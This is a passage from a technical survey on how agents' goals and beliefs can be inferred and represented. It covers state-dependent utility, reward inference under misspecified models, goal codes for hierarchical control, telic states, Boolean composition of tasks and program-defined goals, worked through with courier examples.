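|---|---|---|
| Her probability | 10% | 90% |
| Value of £1 to her | 3 | 1 |
| Alternative probability | 25% | 75% |
| Value of £1 in the alternative | 1 | 1 |

The wife accepts the same bets as somebody who puts her husband's chance of recovery at 25 per cent and values money equally whether or not he recovers. Ordinary evidence won't distinguish the two. After a test result that is twice as likely if he is going to recover, their probabilities are about 18 and 40 per cent, and they still accept the same bets. But if both adopt a doctor's estimate of 50 per cent, the wife would risk up to £3 to win £1 if he recovers, and the other person would risk only £1.

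Her bets don't even show that she wants him to recover. Adding 1,000 to the utility of every outcome in which he recovers adds the same amount to the score of every bet, so she would still choose the same bets.

This ambiguity affects a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived both probabilities and utilities from choices. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, his probabilities are unique only if we assume that the same prize has the same utility in every state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) distinguishes this assumption from the weaker condition that the agent ranks prizes the same way in every state. The wife meets the weaker condition, since she always prefers more money to less. We can test only the weaker condition by observing choices.

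Savage called the problem serious in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, but said he would live with it "until something better comes along". Some theorists don't consider it a problem, because they see the probabilities as only a convenient part of a model that predicts choices. Tsakas replies that people often want to know the beliefs themselves. An investor who asks a property expert about future prices doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house. *Realism and representations in decision theory* also holds that models which predict the same preferences may describe different states of mind. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that several probabilities fit the same choices, and offer an economic reason for selecting one.

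Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something else. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and his wife isn't told which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no further reason to care which he got, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs. Say she thinks the chance that he got the placebo is 20 per cent if he recovers and 60 per cent if he doesn't. These have to average 50 per cent, so with q as her overall probability that he recovers in the trial,

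0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.5

which gives q = 0.25. Her probability of recovery with the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 10 per cent, which is the belief we were looking for. The method still assumes that she doesn't care about the drug for its own sake, but an experimenter can choose a question for which this is plausible. Where there is no trial, the question might be whether a doctor who predicts recovery is an expert or a fraud.

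*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI systems, whose behaviour only partly reveals their model of the world. A courier who never takes the coast road may dislike it or wrongly believe it is flooded. If he then learns the road is dry, we can't predict whether he will take it without knowing which explanation is true.

### Rewards inferred from a wrong model

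No model of human behaviour is exactly right. Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate work out how wrong each of three common models can be before someone using it infers the wrong goal.

| Assumed model | What can be wrong if the best policies have to come out right | What can be wrong if the whole policy order has to come out right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Anything, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only β |
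| Maximum return plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only the weight of the bonus |
| Optimal | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose a courier with goal A makes 50, 30 and 20 per cent of his trips to X, Y and Z. These frequencies don't fit the Boltzmann model for any β. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers rewards of ln(50/20) ≈ 0.92, ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41 and 0, and so correctly identifies X as the best town. But under the inferred rewards, a gamble between X and Z is better than a certain trip to Y once the chance of X exceeds 44 per cent, whereas the threshold under goal A is 67 per cent.

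Errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor γ are worse. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models, any such error, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one, on a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1.

The three-state chain shows how this can happen. Suppose an optimal agent with γ = 0.91 goes straight to G, and the learner assumes γ = 0.9. The learner can't rule out potential shaping at 0.9, so it might infer the original reward plus shaping with a potential of −100 at s1. For an agent with γ = 0.91, each lap between s0 and s1 then earns −90 + 0.91 × 100 = 1. Looping forever is worth about 5.8, compared with 1.9 for going straight to G. This only happens if the potential is below about −19, so limiting the size of the inferred rewards would prevent it here. But people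 often choose γ rather arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate were surprised that it mattered so much.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if a model's predicted policy changes smoothly with the reward, tiny errors in the observed policy can lead it to infer the opposite goal. For example, with β = 1 and rewards of 0.003, 0.002 and 0 for three towns, a courier drives to each town on about a third of his trips. Reversing the signs of the rewards reverses his preferences but changes each share by only about 0.1 percentage points or less. The proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice and suggest excluding.

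Demonstrators may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents whose average shortfall from optimal behaviour shrinks to zero over time. An observer can generally infer only the preferred action in each state from their behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational learner's behaviour reveals more, but according to the paper, such a learner would already have to know the exact value of every action.

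### Does every behaviour maximise something?

The fourth pair in the courier's table gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and we can construct such a reward for any policy. A utility function can likewise give 1 to the history that an agent produces and 0 to all others. We therefore can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from the claim that it maximises some utility function unless we restrict the function.

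One restriction is that the courier cares only about which town he reaches. He faces four choices, one when all three roads are open and one for each pair of roads. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible combinations of choices, but only six of them fit a strict ranking of the towns. For example, no strict ranking fits if he goes to X when all three roads are open but to Y when only the roads to X and Y are open. The claim that he maximises a utility function over towns could therefore turn out to be false.

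We can always rescue the claim by describing the outcomes more finely. For example, we can treat "Y when Z was closed" and "Y when Z was open" as different outcomes. Some finer descriptions are reasonable, as with the person who likes a raincoat only in the rain. But if every set of open roads gets its own outcomes, all 24 patterns fit again. Requiring a simple utility function limits this, because 20 numbers are unlikely to predict a million choices correctly by accident. Requiring the same function to explain behaviour in new environments also limits it.

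If the planner can be anything, any ranking of the towns fits all 24 patterns, even when the utility function is restricted. A claim about an agent's goal can fail a test only if it includes an assumption about how the agent pursues that goal.

### Two copies of one program

One program can arguably have different goals when it runs in different places. Suppose two couriers run identical copies of a program that tries to get as many parcels as possible into its own van. The copies respond in the same way to the same observations, so they pass every test for equivalent programs. But one is trying to get the parcels into van 1 and the other into van 2, so they compete if only one parcel is left.

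Whether the two couriers have the same goal depends on what a goal ranks. If it ranks situations from the agent's own point of view, both couriers want "more parcels for me", and their goals are the same. If it ranks states of the world, their goals differ, because a world with three parcels in van 1 and one in van 2 is worth 3 to the first courier and 1 to the second. The program's code doesn't determine which of these two utility functions it maximises, because "my van" refers to a particular van only once the program is running in it.

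A program that tries to fill van 1, wherever it is running, has the same goal in both senses. Someone who watches only the courier in van 1 can't tell whether its program is trying to fill van 1 or to fill its own van. But if each program also runs in van 2, the copy trying to fill its own van keeps its parcels, while the copy trying to fill van 1 hands them over.

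## Equivalent goals that are not equally easy to use

Even when two goals are equivalent, one may be easier to work with. Reward shaping can speed up or slow down learning, depending on the potential, and a reward machine with redundant nodes gives the agent more states to learn than the smallest equivalent machine. The form of a goal also affects how easily a designer can read it, compress it and combine it with other goals, and how the agent behaves if its training stops early.

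### What a short code has to keep

Robots that learn from recorded data often divide the work between a planner, which picks a subgoal a few steps ahead, and a controller, which picks the movements to reach it. The subgoal may be a whole camera image, so the planner sends the controller a short code for it instead. HIQL, a prominent method of this kind, learns the code by training a network to predict values. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that a code can predict every value perfectly and still leave the controller unable to pick the right movements.

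Their example is an agent on the integer line. Each move takes it one step left or right and costs 1 until it reaches its goal. If γ = 0.9, the agent is at 5 and its goal is 8, the value of its position is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. If its goal is 2, the value is also −2.71. In general,

V(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s − g|) / (1 − γ)

so the distance to the goal determines the value. But the agent has to step right to reach 8 and left to reach 2, and a controller that receives only the distance, 3, can't tell which. A controller with a memory could take a step and check whether the distance had fallen, but these controllers see only the current state and the code.

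Let Z be the code for goal G in state S, V the value of that state and A the best action there. Hyeon and colleagues define two properties:

- The code is value-sufficient if I(V; G | S, Z) = 0.
- The code is action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0.

The second quantity is the number of bits the full goal would add about the best action, given the state and the code. If goals 2 and 8 are equally likely, knowing the full goal settles the choice between left and right, which adds 1 bit. The distance is therefore value-sufficient but falls 1 bit short of action sufficiency. A code that gives only the direction is action-sufficient but not value-sufficient, because it doesn't distinguish goal 8 from goal 9, whose values are −2.71 and −3.44. Neither property implies the other, so the value of a state and the best action there are incomparable observables.

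For a value-sufficient code, the shortfall in bits is

I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term is the information the goal adds about the best action once we know the value, and the second is the information the code adds. The shortfall is 1 − 0 = 1 for the distance and 1 − 1 = 0 for the signed difference s − g. Hyeon and colleagues also prove that no amount of data or training lets a controller make up the shortfall.

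They tested this on a 4 × 4 grid where an agent moves two cubes, a task small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Across a large set of codes, success depended much more on the action shortfall than on the value shortfall. They had first seen the problem in simulations of a robot arm, where they gave controllers the correct subgoals from an optimal run to rule out planning errors. Controllers with value-based codes still did much worse than those with codes trained to predict actions, even though the learned values rose correctly towards the goal.

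The table shows success rates for the full system with each kind of code, and for GCIQL, a method without a planner.

| Task | HIQL, value-based code | HIQL, action-based code | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% | 69% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| Scene | 56% | 78% | 53% |
| Cubes, from images | 5% | 53% | 1% |
| Scene, from images | 23% | 53% | 10% |

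The action-based code outperformed the value-based code in every comparison, but GCIQL performed best with two cubes, where the planner may not be worth using.

Sending the controller the whole subgoal without a code preserves everything it needs, but succeeded only 27 per cent of the time with two cubes and 23 per cent with three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to the planner, which has trouble predicting all the irrelevant detail in a raw subgoal. A good code therefore has to be easy to predict as well as action-sufficient, and their theory covers only action-sufficiency.

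Extra information can help a learner rather than hinder it. For example, a learner can store the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. If it still chooses by the average, its preferences stay the same, but Abel and Ho note that storing the distribution can help it generalise.

### Experiences that a goal treats alike

Hyeon and colleagues' codes merge goals, whereas Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, start from a single goal and merge experiences. They define a goal as a ranking of experiences (strictly, of probability distributions over experiences) and call each group of equally good ones a telic state, from the Greek *telos* ("end"). Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route there as the same. If she also wants coffee, she has to separate the routes that pass her favourite café from the rest.

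Telic states can lose information in the same way as the distance on the integer line. Suppose the walker is as likely to reach the park from a street north of it as from one south of it. The two half-finished walks are equally good, so they belong to the same telic state, but she has to turn left in one and right in the other. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) let an agent choose its actions based only on its estimated telic state, and they acknowledge that the grouping loses information and may not be optimal.

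In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) treat two policies as equivalent if their chances of success differ by at most ε, since real agents can't detect tiny differences. This doesn't quite work as a definition of equivalence. If ε is 5 percentage points, a policy that succeeds 55 per cent of the time is equivalent to one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and to one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but the 50 and 60 per cent policies aren't equivalent to each other, so the policies don't fall into separate groups. The paper's example avoids this problem by using fixed cut-offs.

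A coarse goal can also leave an agent with nothing to aim for. Suppose the walker passes the café on 5 per cent of her walks, and her goal distinguishes only between doing so at least 90 per cent of the time and doing so less often. Each time she revises her policy, she can change it by at most 1 bit, where moving from probability q to probability p costs

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

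Going from 5 to 90 per cent takes 3.4 bits, which is too much for one revision. Amir and colleagues' algorithm therefore adds a telic state in between. Here it could be the policies near 45 per cent, which she can reach with just under 1 bit. Going from there to 90 per cent takes only 0.65 bits. The new goal has the same best policies as the old one, but it ranks 45 per cent above 5 per cent, while the old goal ranked them equally. This difference in order makes the new goal easier to pursue.

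### Combining goals without combining behaviours

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) shows how to combine goals with "and", "or" and "not" so that an agent can pursue the combined goal without further training. The goals must share an environment without randomness or discounting, and their rewards may differ only where an episode ends. Every ending earns one of two rewards, such as 2 for success and 0 for failure. At each ending, "and" takes the lower of the two goals' rewards, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps success and failure.

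Suppose a courier is on a straight road, with town X 2 km to his left, Z 3 km to his left and Y 5 km to his right. Each kilometre carries a penalty of 0.1, and he can drive through a town without stopping. Goal 1 is to deliver to X or Y, and goal 2 is to deliver to Y or Z. Under either goal, the nearest acceptable town is on the left, so he drives left. But only Y satisfies both goals, and it is on his right. Blending "drive left" with "drive left" can't produce "drive right". A cleverer way of combining behaviours therefore couldn't help this courier, though it might have helped Abel and Ho's rat, which missed the small cheeses when it averaged two routes.

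Ordinary values don't help him either. Driving left is worth 1.8 under goal 1 and 1.7 under goal 2, while driving right is worth 1.6 and 1.5. The lower value is 1.7 for left and 1.5 for right, so left still scores higher. This is because an ordinary value reflects only the most attractive ending and leaves out what it would take to reach the others. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for every ending, with a large penalty for ending anywhere else.

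| | Ending at X | Ending at Y | Ending at Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 (X or Y) | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Goal 2 (Y or Z) | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Goal 1 and goal 2 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Goal 1 or goal 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Not goal 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 |

Each entry in the third row is the lower of the two numbers above it. The highest of these is for Y, so the courier drives right.

Earlier methods approximated "and" by averaging the two goals' rewards. Averaging also sends the courier to Y here, but if Y were 13 km away, the average would be higher for X (0.8 against 0.7), even though X satisfies only one goal.

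The fixed pair of rewards gives the goals the common scale they lacked when we added utilities. Doubling all of goal 2's rewards and costs would give an equivalent goal, but "goal 1 or goal 2" would then send the courier to Z instead of X. The algebra excludes the doubled version, so this can't happen.

In a grid of four rooms, an agent that had learned to reach the top two rooms and the left two rooms could immediately pursue all 16 combinations of rooms. Learning a value for every ending took more samples per goal than learning ordinary values, so the method is worthwhile only for an agent that will face many goals.

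Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that the agent needs to learn the values for only two goals, one that accepts every ending and one that accepts none, however many endings there are. This is enough because each column of the courier's table contains only two different numbers, one for when that ending counts as a success and one for when it doesn't. To pursue "goal 1 and goal 2", the agent works out which towns are on both lists, then uses the success number for those towns and the other number for the rest.

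This shortcut can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one road leads to X 60 per cent of the time and otherwise to a dead end, another does the same for Z, and a third leads to X or Z with even odds. A courier who will accept either town should take the third road, which always leads to one of them. But the first road is better for reaching X and the second is better for reaching Z, so a method that considers one town at a time won't choose the third. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with n possible endings, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of acceptable endings can require a different action, which means up to 1,023 different actions for ten towns.

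### Goals that people can read

A list of acceptable endings is easy to read, but most goals people set themselves are more complicated. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected such goals by asking people online to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. The researchers translated the 98 games by hand into a small programming language, which may have lost some detail. Each program describes what the player has to do and how to score it, and a computer can run it on a record of someone's play. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

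Writing goals as programs makes it easy to see that people reuse parts. The researchers counted 126 different structures, ignoring which objects they used. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, and 63 appeared only once. Three of the common structures combine to make a simple game of throwing a ball into a bin. Replacing "ball" with "block" in such a program gives a new game, while a table of rewards for the same room would need changes to every entry that depended on a ball or a block.

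Goals written as programs are easy to take apart, so a computer can also invent them. Davidson and colleagues trained a scoring rule to distinguish the human games from randomly damaged copies, using 89 features of each program. A search then repeatedly altered programs and kept the best it found of each kind. Half of the 2,000 games it produced scored higher than the median human game.

One of the generated games multiplied the number of successes by 0.4. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change how one should play, but it makes a reader look for a reason that isn't there. The scoring rule can also give two programs different ratings for human-likeness even when they give every possible game the same score, because its features include whether a program contains redundant expressions.

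Another 100 people rated games without knowing where the games came from. Generated games of the same kinds as human ones received similar ratings, with no significant difference on any of seven questions. Generated games of new kinds were harder to understand and less fun to play than the human games. Each part usually made sense, but the parts didn't always fit together. A computer can run any combination of parts the language allows, even one that people wouldn't want to play.

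Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise turning all goals directly into reward functions, both when people specify goals for machines and when agents set their own. The bedroom games support part of this criticism. A program that gives rewards is still a reward function of the player's history, but it preserves the parts that people use to explain or change the game.

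### When training stops early

Two goals with the same best policy can also lead to different results if the agent never reaches that policy. Suppose a courier with the original three roads starts by choosing each equally often. After every round of training, we multiply the probability of each road by exp(0.1 × its reward) and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t rounds they are proportional to

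exp(0.1 t × reward)

which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.1t. Training this courier for longer is the same as raising β, and after 10 rounds he makes exactly the choices in the first table of goals A to E. The table below gives his average reward by the standard of goal A, whichever goal we train him on.

| Trained on | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A (3, 2, 0) | 2.64 | 2.99 |
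| B (6, 4, 0) | 2.87 | 3.00 |
| C (3, 1, 0) | 2.76 | 3.00 |
| D (3, 0, 2) | 2.19 | 2.98 |
| E (8, 7, 5) | 2.64 | 2.99 |

With enough training, all five approach the maximum of 3. Before that, E follows the same path as A, and B follows it twice as fast. D does worst because a courier who misses X usually ends up in Z, which is worthless under A.

After 10 rounds, training the courier on C gives a better result by A's standard than training him on A. The gap between the two best towns is 2 under C and only 1 under A, so he learns to prefer X to Y sooner. A designer with little time to train him might therefore choose C, although it isn't equivalent to her real goal by the stricter tests. She would regret choosing C if the courier later had to choose between Y and a gamble on X or Z.

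Similarly, in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiment, described earlier, two potentials with the same optimal policies led to very different numbers of deaths early in training. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof kept the goal fixed and compared two ways of building its values. The first method used two goals, one that accepts everything and one that accepts nothing. The second combined a larger set of base goals with "and", "or" and "not". Both methods give the same values once training is complete. In grids with 4, 8 and 16 possible endings, both eventually reached the optimal policy, but the first earned higher returns at every earlier stage, given the same amount of training per value function.

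The researchers suspect that combining unfinished estimates adds to their errors, particularly with "not". To get the values for "not goal 1", the agent adds the values for accepting everything and accepting nothing, then subtracts the values for goal 1. Suppose turning right is the better way to a town, and its estimated advantage over turning left is 0.2 for accepting everything, 0.1 for accepting nothing and 0.5 for goal 1. All three estimates favour turning right, but the combination gives 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the agent turns left. When training is complete, the three advantages are equal, so the combination also favours turning right.

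In a video game where the agent learned from images, the larger set of base goals did better when each value function got the same amount of training. But it had more functions to learn, and when the total amount of training was the same, the method with only two functions did better.
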